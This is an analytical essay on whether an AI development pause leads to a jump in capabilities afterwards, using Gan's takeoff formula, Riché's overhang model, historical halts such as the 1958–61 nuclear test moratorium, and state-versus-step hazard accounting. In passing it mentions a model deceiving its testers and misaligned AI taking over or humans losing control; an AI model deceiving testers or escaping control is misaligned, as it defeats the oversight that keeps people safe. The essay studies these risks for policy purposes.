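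A company could also use some of the compute that a pause frees to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Most of the chips would stay in use throughout, which should make it easier to pay for new ones. But the company would have to find buyers for the extra service, perhaps at much lower prices.

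In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (November 30, 2026), the blogger wolajacy argued that a pause would end the investment boom. wolajacy thinks that only better chips and rising investment fundamentally drive AI progress, and that investment would be hard to restart because it depends on momentum and market mood. On this view, a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, and would leave only gradual chip improvements to drive progress.

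wolajacy opposes a pause because superintelligence might then never arrive. This is nearly the reverse of the older objection. If investment never recovers, capabilities rise more slowly after a pause than they would have without one, so critics can't consistently predict both a lasting AI winter and a jump from the same pause. They could predict a jump after a short pause and a winter after a long one.

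Investors were already nervous that month. The economist Paul Krugman noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the largest cloud-computing companies had fallen 27% from their peak and that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared. Krugman expects a burst AI bubble to cause a recession, followed by a painfully slow recovery. His prediction is about the whole economy after investors lose faith in AI profits, but a pause after a dangerous-capability finding could affect investors differently, because the finding would also be evidence that the technology is powerful.

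*Are we slowing down AI progress?*, a September note from the asset manager Invesco, was much more optimistic. It predicted that a slowdown would only briefly disrupt the investment boom, because existing models are good enough for more people and businesses to adopt, and their capabilities will get cheaper. However, asset managers have an interest in calm markets, and Invesco also doubted that developers were serious about slowing down. The note offers little information about what would happen if developers stopped for a year.

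### A formula for the climb after a pause

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that resumes work with more compute than it had when it stopped. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Its main scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, including an estimate that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed.

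In this scenario, compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so compute growth alone doubles it every 12 months. Better models also speed up research, making it ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start with the same compute. As a result, capability grows slowly for about a year and then rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months.

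The formula for a pause follows from the assumption that reaching a given level of capability takes a fixed amount of research capacity, added up over time. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, so *t* months after the start of the takeoff period it is proportional to e^(g·t), where g = ln 2 / 12. The total capacity used by month *t* is the area under that curve, (e^(g·t) − 1)/g.

Suppose that developers would reach some level at month t₀ without a pause, and that they reach it at month tₚ with a pause of *d* months that begins at month *z*. In the case with the pause, they work from the start until month *z*, and again from month z + d until month tₚ. The total must be the same either way. After multiplying everything by g, this gives:

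e^(g·t₀) − 1 = (e^(g·z) − 1) + (e^(g·tₚ) − e^(g·(z+d)))

Rearranging gives the arrival date:

e^(g·tₚ) = e^(g·t₀) + e^(g·z) × (e^(g·d) − 1)

Without a pause, the takeoff period ends at month 18, so t₀ is 18 and e^(g·t₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.828. A 12-month pause at the very start adds 1 × (2 − 1), which makes 3.828. The value of 2^(t/12) reaches 3.828 at month 23.2, so the 12-month pause delays the end of the period by about 5.2 months. Since work resumes at month 12, the climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18.

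If the same pause begins at month 15, e^(g·z) is 2^1.25, or 2.378, and the total is 5.207. The period then ends at about month 28.6. Work resumes at month 27, so the remaining rise in capabilities takes about 1.6 months instead of three. Capabilities rise faster than after the early pause, but developers regain less of the lost time because so little of the rise remains, and they finish 10.6 months late.

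In both cases, research capacity doubles during the pause, so capabilities at first rise twice as fast as they would have from the same level without a pause. After the early pause, the ratio between the two rates falls to about 1.35 by the end of the period, because compute would also have grown as capabilities rose without a pause. After the late pause, the ratio is still about 1.84 at the end.

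The result for the late pause depends on how strongly compute speeds up research. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the remaining rise in capabilities would take about 0.9 months instead of 1.6. The result doesn't depend on the 18-month estimate. If the whole period lasted three years and the pause began three months before its end, the remaining rise would still take 1.6 months.

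### When a dangerous finding comes late

Developers are more likely to find dangerous capabilities when their models are already strong. At month 15 in Gan's scenario, AI has fully automated software engineering and is almost halfway to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. If a developer then pauses because it finds its model too dangerous to improve, the second half takes under seven weeks after work resumes, compared with three months without a pause.

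Seven weeks is less than the three months Forethought gave for a single training run. Capability in Gan's model rises continuously, with no allowance for training time. The real rise would take longer than the formula predicts, unless developers could use their extra chips to shorten training a great deal or get most of the gain from improving an existing model.

Another simplification makes the formula underestimate the jump. In Gan's model, compute speeds up research but doesn't directly make models more capable. In reality, a developer with four times as many chips could also put four times as much compute into its first training run and get a better model without further research. It's hard to say whether the extra compute or the training time has the larger effect. The extra compute matters more if one large run can produce most of the gain, and training time matters more if developers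 need several runs in a row.

### Stored insights and lost investment

Gan's formula lets chips build up during a pause but not insights. Research stops at month *z* and resumes where it left off. That fits a pause on all capability research, but if only the largest runs stop, developers would go on testing new methods. A simple extension, which isn't in Gan's paper, is to divide the remaining research by a factor *m*. If *r* is the number of months left without a pause, the number of months left after it, *s*, is given by:

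e^(g·s) = 1 + (e^(g·r) − 1) / (m × e^(g·d))

Setting m = 1 gives the same results as before. With m = 2, researchers do half of the remaining research during the pause. The climb after the early pause then takes 6.5 months instead of 11.2, and the period ends at month 18.5, only two weeks later than without a pause. With m = 2.2, the period would end on the original date. The climb after the late pause falls from 1.6 months to 0.8.

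The same value of *m* requires very different amounts of work in the two cases. For the early pause, developers would normally do half of the remaining research in their first 11 months, so they would have to work at almost full speed throughout the pause to do that much. For the late pause, half of the remaining research would normally take about seven weeks, and they have a year to do it. So *m* = 2 is a modest assumption for a late pause if smaller experiments continue and their results hold at large scale.

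The model can also show the effect of losing investment. The table below gives the time from the end of a 12-month pause to the end of the takeoff period. Its last row is a rough version of the AI winter that wolajacy expects, in which developers keep their existing chips but their compute doubles only every two and a half years during and after the pause.

| What happens to compute and research | Pause at the start (18 months left) | Pause at month 15 (3 months left) |
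| --- | --- | --- |
| Full catch-up with the path without a pause | 6 months | 0 months |
| Compute keeps doubling every six months, and researchers do half of the remaining research during the pause | 6.5 months | 0.8 months |
| Compute keeps doubling every six months, but research stops (Gan's model) | 11.2 months | 1.6 months |
| Restart, with no growth in compute during the pause and the usual growth afterwards | 18 months | 3 months |
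| Compute doubles only every two and a half years, during the pause and afterwards | 23.9 months | 2.8 months |

If investment collapsed after an early pause, capabilities would not jump when work resumed, and the climb would take about six months longer than if nobody had paused. After a late pause, a collapse would barely change the speed of the climb, because developers could finish the little research that remained with the chips they already had. The critics' argument that a pause would slow later progress by drying up investment is therefore much stronger for an early pause.

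Stopping production of chips that can train leading models would also remove much of the jump. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years, during which factories would switch to chips that can only run existing models. Gan assumes that compute grows regardless of the rule, but that would no longer hold for training compute. The restart row would then be a better guide, although developers could still build up insights by using the new chips to run existing models as research assistants.

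### A model with several overhangs

Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware and software as three separate pools of possible improvement. Capability depends on how much of each pool developers have used, measured in factors of ten. Takeoff begins when capability reaches a fixed threshold, for example when AI can do more than 90% of cognitive work. Riché calls whatever remains in the pools an overhang, which is a broader use of the word because it includes methods nobody has discovered yet.

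Since the threshold is fixed, developers with more money and better chips reach it with less efficient software. That leaves more software improvements to make during the takeoff. The software pool is the largest in the model, and AI researchers can use it up fastest because they don't have to wait for new factories or data centers. A developer can also use the computer that trained an AI to run many copies of it as researchers. A larger training computer can run more copies, although under the model's assumptions, 100 times as many copies do only ten times as much research.

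Riché compared a baseline with a case in which developers used up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year without the effect of running many copies of an AI, and from 24 to 52 with it. Even the baseline speed amounts to a tenfold gain about every two weeks. Riché warns that the numbers are illustrative and that the relative change matters more. Much of the speed comes from an arbitrary assumption that developers use up the pools about 100 times faster once takeoff begins.

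Neither case simulates a pause. Riché argues that a pause that mainly slowed software research would have a similar effect to faster investment, because in both cases developers would reach the threshold with more software improvements left to make. A commenter objected that the model treats the investment pool as fixed, even though growing chip production doubles it every couple of years. If so, waiting would also let developers scale up their largest training run further later on.

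Riché's model and the extended version of Gan's formula seem to give opposite results for software research during a pause because they differ in when developers apply what they learn. In Gan's formula, a larger *m* makes capabilities rise faster after the pause. In Riché's model, more software progress before takeoff makes takeoff slower, because less remains to discover. If a rule caps only the size of training runs, developers can use new methods under the cap as they find them, so capabilities rise gradually and there is less to gain later. If the rule forbids any increase in the capabilities of the strongest models, developers can't use new methods until it ends, and every method they find adds to the jump in capabilities afterwards.

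## Other technologies that were halted and restarted

If stored-up inputs usually cause a jump once a halt ends, the history of technology should contain examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) and found no good ones.

Heninger used two collections of data, which together gave him several hundred graphs. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity made. AI Impacts' investigation of sudden progress has 21 case studies, most of which list record performances, such as the highest speed or energy reached.

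He looked for technologies that had a clear trend, then a pause, then fast growth back to the old trend. He also required that something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and that better inputs had driven the growth afterwards. Inputs are things the technology depends on, like engines for cars or chips for AI. He also considered products that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

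No case met every condition. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and in many others growth was no faster after a pause than before it. Sudden leaps were uncommon, and they followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause.

### Fast cars and slow cables

The closest case was the land speed record. World War II stopped progress in 1939, and apart from one new record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 miles per hour in September 1963 and had reached 600 by November 1965. The history site Lynceans counts ten records in two and a half years. Still, the record didn't quite return to its prewar trend, and it soon stalled again.

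The war explains only the first six of those 24 years. When it ended, drivers still couldn't buy the best new engines, and there was no jump. Breedlove's first jet record was only 13 miles per hour faster than the 1947 record. Progress sped up from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the second jet car in 1964, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*. By then Breedlove was competing with the half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons, whose jet cars reached 413 and then 434 miles per hour that October, according to Michigan Public (2024).

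Heninger notes that record-breaking cars never attracted much money, and that someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more. The speed record would then have risen more smoothly. With AI, a rule rather than a lack of money would hold developers back, so their wealth would help them use the stored inputs sooner once the rule ended.

The graph that best matches the pattern shows the performance of optical cables, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance. Performance rose, stalled, then climbed quickly back to the old trend. Researchers kept working during the stall, which happened because the fourth generation of cable needed three major design changes at once, while most generations needed one. Particle accelerators also slowed down whenever a design neared its limits and sped up again with the next design. Heninger excludes both cases because he is studying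 the effects of bans. The cables show that a technology can return to its trend after a delay, at least if researchers keep working during it.

Prohibition is a weak test of whether progress speeds up after a pause. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but other countries kept making it, and industry in general got more efficient during those years. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs dropped suddenly. But consumption also depends on taxes, habits and income, and the ban ended during the Great Depression.

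Nuclear power is better evidence of what people expect after a halt than of what happens. Construction costs in the United States fell in the 1960s, then rose steeply as safety rules multiplied. Advocates think looser rules could make plants about ten times cheaper. If they expected a full overhang, they would extend the old trend to today and predict plants a million times cheaper. Heninger doubts that the trend would have lasted that long. He fitted it to only four years of data, and the cost of steel and concrete would have stopped the fall much earlier. The example is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a halt of a year or two.

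### Why jumps might be rare

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. The first is that temporary bans tend to last. Governments find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them. When a ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. If the ban ends, the rules that replace it are often stricter than those in place before it.

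The AI pauses of 2026 were decisions by companies rather than legal requirements, so the companies needed nobody's permission to resume. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning after two weeks, and Anthropic set its own date for reconsidering its delay.

Bans may also drive away money and talent. Investors can move to another field quickly. Staff and students move more slowly, but they might leave if they expected a ban to last more than a few years. Heninger was writing about new technologies that don't yet make a profit and so depend on hype. AI developers already earn a lot from existing models, so this explanation applies to them mainly in a long pause.

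The third explanation is that the input loses a major customer. Record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so jet engines kept improving without them. AI, by contrast, is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips. But if only one developer stops, chipmakers can sell to its competitors, so Gan's assumption that compute keeps growing is more reasonable for a pause by a single company than for a worldwide ban.

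### Warships between the wars

Readers of Heninger's essay suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly stopped battleship construction, while aircraft and the techniques for flying them from ships kept improving. The limits expired at the end of 1936. By one reader's count, the United States had seven large aircraft carriers when the war began and built 27 more during it.

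Heninger then looked at data on the total tonnage of navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He decided not to trust the data because they mixed warships with support ships and seemed at some points to be wrong by a factor of ten.

Better data might not settle the matter, since countries build warships mainly in response to threats. The United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan even without a treaty. The halt was also incomplete, because Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty.

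### The nuclear test halt

The halt to nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, which Heninger's essay doesn't discuss, is a closer parallel to an AI pause. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped test explosions in late 1958. The United States first committed to stopping for one year, then extended the commitment. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 tests in 65 days (Ogle, 1985, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*). The yearly totals below are from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

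| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 |

Nearly everything except full tests continued during the halt. The American stockpile grew from 7,345 weapons in 1958 to 22,229 in 1961, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). Los Alamos Science (1983) reports that American scientists made substantial progress in mathematical modeling. They also ran small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy and revealed safety faults in some weapons, but engineers couldn't make some of the necessary design changes until full testing resumed, according to *Hydronuclear experiments*. An AI pause that stopped only the largest training runs would similarly leave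 developers with more hardware, better theory and ideas they hadn't tried at full scale.

The two main rivals were in very different positions when the halt in nuclear testing ended. In a March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House), President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had secretly prepared for its tests for many months. He said more than half of them were for developing new weapons, and he reported substantial gains. Kennedy was announcing new American tests and had reason to stress those gains, but he also said the Soviet tests alone had not given the Soviet Union superiority.

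The United States had dismantled most of its test facilities. The Army had about 1,000 people at Eniwetok, the American proving ground in the Pacific, at the end of 1958, and its task group there was down to 20 a year later. Some weapons scientists had moved to other fields, according to Time's *The Atom*. American underground tests resumed within weeks of the Soviet ones, but the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told colleagues that the American tests went much more slowly than expected and produced much poorer measurements, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Atmospheric tests had to wait until spring 1962. That June, the first two attempts at a high-altitude explosion by missile failed. The test team destroyed the first warhead after radar lost track of the missile, and the second missile blew up about a minute after launch.

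The United States carried out 96 nuclear tests in 1962, more than in any year before the halt. A team that has lost practice and equipment may be slow for some months after restarting and then become very fast.

Whether the three countries caught up depends on which year's testing rate is used as the baseline. They carried out 246 tests from 1959 to 1962, which is more than the 220 they would have carried out at the 1957 rate but only about half the 464 they would have carried out at the 1958 rate. The 1958 rate is probably too high a baseline, because the countries had reason to hurry tests through before the halt began.

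A burst of nuclear tests doesn't necessarily mean a jump in capability, because tests are experiments. There is no good yearly measure of how advanced each country's warheads were, so nobody can say whether the warheads returned to an earlier trend. The tests do suggest that designers can store up ideas during a halt and try many of them quickly afterwards.

The test halt also fits Heninger's explanations badly. It outlasted its original term but ended abruptly, because it depended on restraint between rivals and one of them withdrew. Weapons production grew instead of shrinking. The loss of people and equipment did slow the American restart, and Kennedy thought any similar halt would cause the same loss. He said a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. The Soviet Union avoided much of that loss by preparing in secret.

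### Two halts in biology

In 1974, scientists working through the National Academy of Sciences asked colleagues to suspend certain kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The Academy had no power to enforce this request, which was narrower than the ban on all such work that Heninger describes. About seven months later, the Asilomar conference replaced it with voluntary guidelines. These still prohibited especially dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty. The National Institutes of Health later required its grantees to follow similar guidelines.

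Permitted research then moved quickly. Genentech, founded in 1976, had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978. It's hard to call this catch-up, because the technique was only about two years old when the halt began and had no established trend to catch up to. The halt also lasted only seven months, which left little time for anything to build up. The episode does support Heninger's claim that some restrictions outlast a temporary ban.

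The second halt began in October 2014, when the United States government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Other research on these viruses continued. So did such experiments with foreign or private money, though the government asked researchers to stop them voluntarily. Tools for reading and editing DNA kept getting better and cheaper during the pause. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 but required an expert review before funding such experiments. By early 2019 it had approved only two projects, both on bird flu.

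No rush of experiments followed the pause, even though the tools had improved for three years, because each project still had to pass a review. Few laboratories wanted to do such experiments, and the results had no large market. AI developers would be under much more commercial pressure to use the advances they had built up during a pause.

### How much the lack of precedents proves

Most of the several hundred graphs are of technologies that nobody ever stopped, so the lack of a good example among them is weaker evidence against a jump than it may seem. The relevant number is how many technologies an outside force halted and later released. Heninger's essay doesn't give that number and discusses only a few candidates.

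If there were five clean cases and none led to a jump, the true frequency of jumps could still be as high as 45%, since at that rate five cases in a row without one would happen about 5% of the time. With 300 clean cases and no jumps, the limit would be about 1%.

The data are also poorly suited to studying short pauses. Many of the series list only record performances, which can be years apart, so a six-month halt followed by two months of catch-up might not show up in them. A six-month pause also creates much more potential for catch-up in AI than in most other fields, because few other technologies have had an input that grew as fast as AI computing capacity.

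Many other technologies were halted and never restarted. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or gave up, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most national nuclear weapons programs. He thinks the true number is higher, because historians notice weapons that exist more readily than ones nobody built. These cases support Heninger's point that halts can last, but they don't show what happens when work resumes. Maas also warns that AI lacks some features that helped past restraint, such as a long development period with no profitable uses.

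Heninger concludes that if a ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than at a much faster one. That is a reasonable starting point for a ban that lasts many years and in which the industry loses its investors, staff and chip orders. For a pause of a few months in which companies keep all three, measurements of how fast chips and algorithms are improving are better evidence than the history of other technologies.

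## Whether a fast rise is more dangerous than a slow one

Even if a pause does lead to a jump in capabilities, the jump does harm only if moving through the same levels of capability faster makes a catastrophe more likely. People on both sides of the 2023 debate mostly assumed that it does. Economists who have tried to work it out have reached more mixed conclusions.

### The case for gradual change

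When progress is gradual, each model is only a little more capable than one people have already used. Developers can see how a model misbehaves, work out a fix and check it on the next model. A fault that would be disastrous in a very capable model, such as deceiving its testers, is likely to appear first in a weaker model that can do less harm. Developers can also use a model they trust to help test the next one, which probably works better when the gap between the two is small. A sudden jump in capabilities leaves less time for this work. One opponent of pauses thought in 2023 that almost all the catastrophic risk from AI with unintended goals came from scenarios in which capabilities rise very fast.

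Institutions also need time, and AI Impacts expects smoother progress to help governments, standard-setters and auditors in particular. Suppose a year passes between the first AI that can break into an ordinary company's network and the first that can break into a well-defended bank. The bank can fix many weaknesses in that year, whereas a sudden jump in capabilities might leave it only a few weeks.

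A fast rise can also give one developer a sudden advantage. If capability rises by one unit a month, a developer two weeks ahead of its competitors is half a unit ahead. At four units a month, the same developer is two units ahead.

The choice is between steady progress and a pause followed by fast progress, but these arguments compare fast progress with slow progress. In the example at the start, developers stop for six months and then gain eight units in two months. Compared with steady progress, they spend about three weeks less on each of the eight units and six months more at the level where they stopped.

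Whether that trade is bad depends partly on how capable models are when developers pause. AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable when developers are close to building very dangerous models, because safety researchers then have stronger models to work with and a clearer understanding of the problem. A pause long before that point adds time when it is of little use and leaves less time at later capability levels, when it would be more useful. Time gained after a dangerous-capability finding is more useful, though developers still go through the levels above the finding faster.

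Whether a fast rise is more dangerous also depends on how people adapt. Some protections improve over time regardless of what models can do, as when a power company replaces its old software over several years or a legislature takes months to pass a law. A pause doesn't hurt this kind of adaptation, because no level of capability arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. But a jump in capabilities hurts adaptation that depends on experience with models at each level, such as noticing a kind of failure that nobody had predicted. The case for gradual change is therefore strongest if the worst faults are hard to foresee from weaker models.

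### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished risks that accumulate for as long as humanity is vulnerable to them from risks tied to a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of the first kind and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of the second. Delaying the creation of that AI gives risks of the first kind more time to accumulate.

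Gan applies the distinction to AI models during the takeoff period. In Gan's model, the hazard is the chance per month that humans permanently lose control over AI, given that they haven't already. State hazard is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and it adds up over time. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up as capability increases.

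Adding up the hazard over a period gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Let *F* be capability and *v* the speed at which it rises. Developers cross a small interval dF in dF/v months. If the state hazard is h(F) a month and the step hazard is k(F) per unit of capability, the total for the whole climb is:

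H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

If capabilities rise twice as fast, people spend half as long living with each dangerous model, which halves the first term. The second term doesn't change, because developers take the same steps at either speed. On this accounting, a fast climb between two levels is safer than a slow one.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach a similar conclusion about technology as a whole. They compare a sudden advance to cutting a slice out of a graph of hazard over time. Society skips some risky years, and the later years are no more dangerous than before. A sudden advance can therefore raise the hazard in the short run and still lower the total.

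The argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, an eventual catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping forever doesn't help either, since even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. In the abstract of the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a pause in AI, because it assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up or slows down together. A pause holds back AI while other work continues, including work on defenses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protections improve on their own schedule. In that case, speeding up the dangerous technology guarantees a catastrophe that slower progress might have avoided.

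### How step hazard depends on speed

Step hazard per month may not rise in direct proportion to speed. Suppose that it equals k × v^p. Crossing one unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the step hazard for that unit is:

k × v^p × (1/v) = k × v^(p−1)

The total over the climb is therefore proportional to speed raised to the power *p* − 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same rule, with a different letter for *p*. The table shows how step hazard changes when developers climb four times as fast.

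| Value of *p* | Step hazard per month | Step hazard for the whole climb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Twice as high | Half as high |
| 1 | 4 times as high | The same |
| 1.5 | 8 times as high | Twice as high |
| 2 | 16 times as high | 4 times as high |

When *p* is 1, each advance carries its own risk regardless of what else is happening, just as pulling the trigger faster in Russian roulette doesn't change the risk of each pull. Catch-up adds step hazard only when *p* is greater than 1. Likewise, according to a passage from the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged, but faster growth adds transition risk (the paper's term for step hazard) if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

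Even then, a pause followed by a jump isn't necessarily worse overall. In the eight-unit example, suppose that state hazard is 0.1% a month at the level where developers stop and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each unit, and that step hazard is 0.1% per unit at the usual speed. Over eight months of steady progress, state hazard adds up to 4% and step hazard to 0.8%, for a total of 4.8%.

With the pause, state hazard adds up to 0.6% during the six months of waiting and 1% during the two-month climb. If *p* is 1, step hazard is still 0.8% and the total is 2.4%. If *p* is 2, step hazard rises to 3.2% and the total is 4.8%, the same as without a pause. If *p* is 3, step hazard is 12.8% and the total is 14.4%. In this example, the pause does no net harm unless the jump more than quadruples step hazard, because developers spend six of the eight months at the least dangerous level.

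### A pause that teaches nothing

The example assumes that developers regain all the lost time. Gan uses the formula for arrival dates described earlier to calculate the effect when they regain only part of it. To isolate the effect of timing, Gan assumes that safety research produces no useful knowledge during or after the pause. Step hazard is proportional to speed, so it cancels out and only state hazard changes.

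For a pause of *d* months that begins at month *z*, at capability F*, the change in cumulative hazard is:

ΔH = d × h(F*) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × C / (e^(g·t₀(F)) + C) dF

where C = e^(g·z) × (e^(g·d) − 1), and the integral runs from F* to the end of the takeoff period.

The first term is the danger of waiting, the length of the pause multiplied by the monthly state hazard of the model in use. The second term is the danger avoided afterwards. In it, t₀′(F) is the time per unit of capability that developers would have spent at each level without a pause, and the fraction is the share of that time they save because compute grew during the pause. A 12-month pause at the start saves them half the time at the lowest levels and about a quarter at the highest.

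In Gan's scenario, the first model's state hazard is 0.00235 a month, so 12 months of waiting add 0.0282, while the faster climb subtracts 0.201. Cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70.3%. On these assumptions, the pause helps because of the faster climb. Without growth in compute, a pause in which nobody learned anything would only add danger.

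For later pauses, the saving from the faster climb doesn't change much, but waiting gets far more dangerous. The two terms are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8, when the model in use is, by the formula, about ten times as dangerous per month as the first one. A pause that begins after that raises the probability of catastrophe. At month 15, waiting for a year adds about 0.62 and the faster climb saves only about 0.25, so the probability rises by about 8 points, to 83%.

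The result depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If state hazard were the same at every capability level, only the length of the takeoff period would matter. The early pause would then add 5.2 months of state hazard, because the takeoff period would end that much later.

By the same accounting, slowing down gradually also raises the probability of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7%, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30 and raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule, which makes developers do their research with models that are 21 months old, raises it by 16.8 points because it adds most of the extra time near the end, when models are most dangerous.

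### How much to trust the numbers

These figures are based on judgment. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then assumed that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range and that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed. Gan notes that other estimates of the overall danger are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%.

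A lower estimate of the probability at full speed makes the effect of a pause smaller but doesn't change its direction. At 10%, with everything else scaled in proportion, the early pause would lower the probability by about 1.2 percentage points. The break-even date would still be month 12.8, because both terms of the formula would shrink by the same factor.

The value of *p* can determine whether a pause raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe. The next table extends Gan's calculation to values of *p* other than 1 and shows how a 12-month pause that yields no new knowledge changes that probability. Step hazard on the path without a pause is the same as in the scenario.

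| Value of *p* | Pause at the start | Pause at month 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Down 8 points | Up 5 points |
| 1 (Gan's assumption) | Down 5 points | Up 8 points |
| 1.5 | Down 1 point | Up 11 points |
| 2 | Up 3 points | Up 14 points |

The early pause becomes harmful when *p* exceeds about 1.6. Catch-up in this scenario is at most twice the usual speed, so even a *p* of 2 adds much less step hazard than it does in the fourfold example.

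In the column for month 15, a pause appears to add danger, and a dangerous-capability finding is likely to come late. The column assumes that researchers learn nothing useful from a year with the dangerous model and that the model stays in use as before. A developer could instead disconnect it from the internet or let only a few people use it. With *p* at 1, reducing the model's state hazard by about 60% during the pause would cancel the added danger. How a developer handles the dangerous model could therefore matter more than how fast capabilities rise afterwards.

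### Counting the people who die while waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes a much broader loss from waiting, the extra years of life that superintelligent AI could give people. He takes the point of view of people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. If superintelligent AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, remaining life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. In his simplest model, launching it immediately would lengthen people's expected lives unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. People who also care about future generations could reasonably accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk, but Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work.

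On this view, catch-up has a benefit because people get whatever AI can do for them sooner. The early pause delays the end of Gan's takeoff period by 5.2 months. An average person with 40 years of life remaining has about a 1% chance of dying in that time, which is smaller than the 4.72-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe from the pause.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. One is that an overhang of compute or algorithms leads to a jump in capabilities that is "riskier than if AI had advanced at a steadier pace throughout". He adds that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker AI. Another is the danger of living longer with AI that already exists. He doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, and his calculations have no term for how fast capabilities rise. The risk in his calculations depends on how much safety work people have done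 by launch.

This may be why many of Bostrom's scenarios favor getting to very capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. In that plan, the fast rise comes before the pause, and nobody releases the system until researchers have studied it. The overhang objection concerns a fast rise after a pause, which leads to models nobody has had time to study. His results therefore provide little evidence about whether that kind of rise is dangerous.

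### What could make step hazard grow faster than speed

Testing is the most obvious reason to expect *p* to exceed 1. Suppose that each month of testing and repairs removes three quarters of the remaining danger of moving up one unit. A week then removes about 29%. Developers who speed up from one unit a month to four have a week to test and repair each unit instead of a month, so each unit carries 71% of the danger it would have without testing or repairs, instead of 25%. That is 2.8 times as much, the same increase as a *p* of 1.75 would give.

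In this example, *p* isn't constant. Skipping tests can make a step at most four times as dangerous, the level reached with no testing at all. Once developers are moving so fast that they barely test, going even faster adds little step hazard per unit, and *p* falls back towards 1. The danger increases most when a jump cuts testing that was removing most of it.

Developers could also refuse to move on until the tests are finished. Testing time would then limit how fast capabilities rise, and much of the jump would disappear. More chips and better AI testers could shorten some tests, but probably not all, because some faults appear only after many people have used a model for months.

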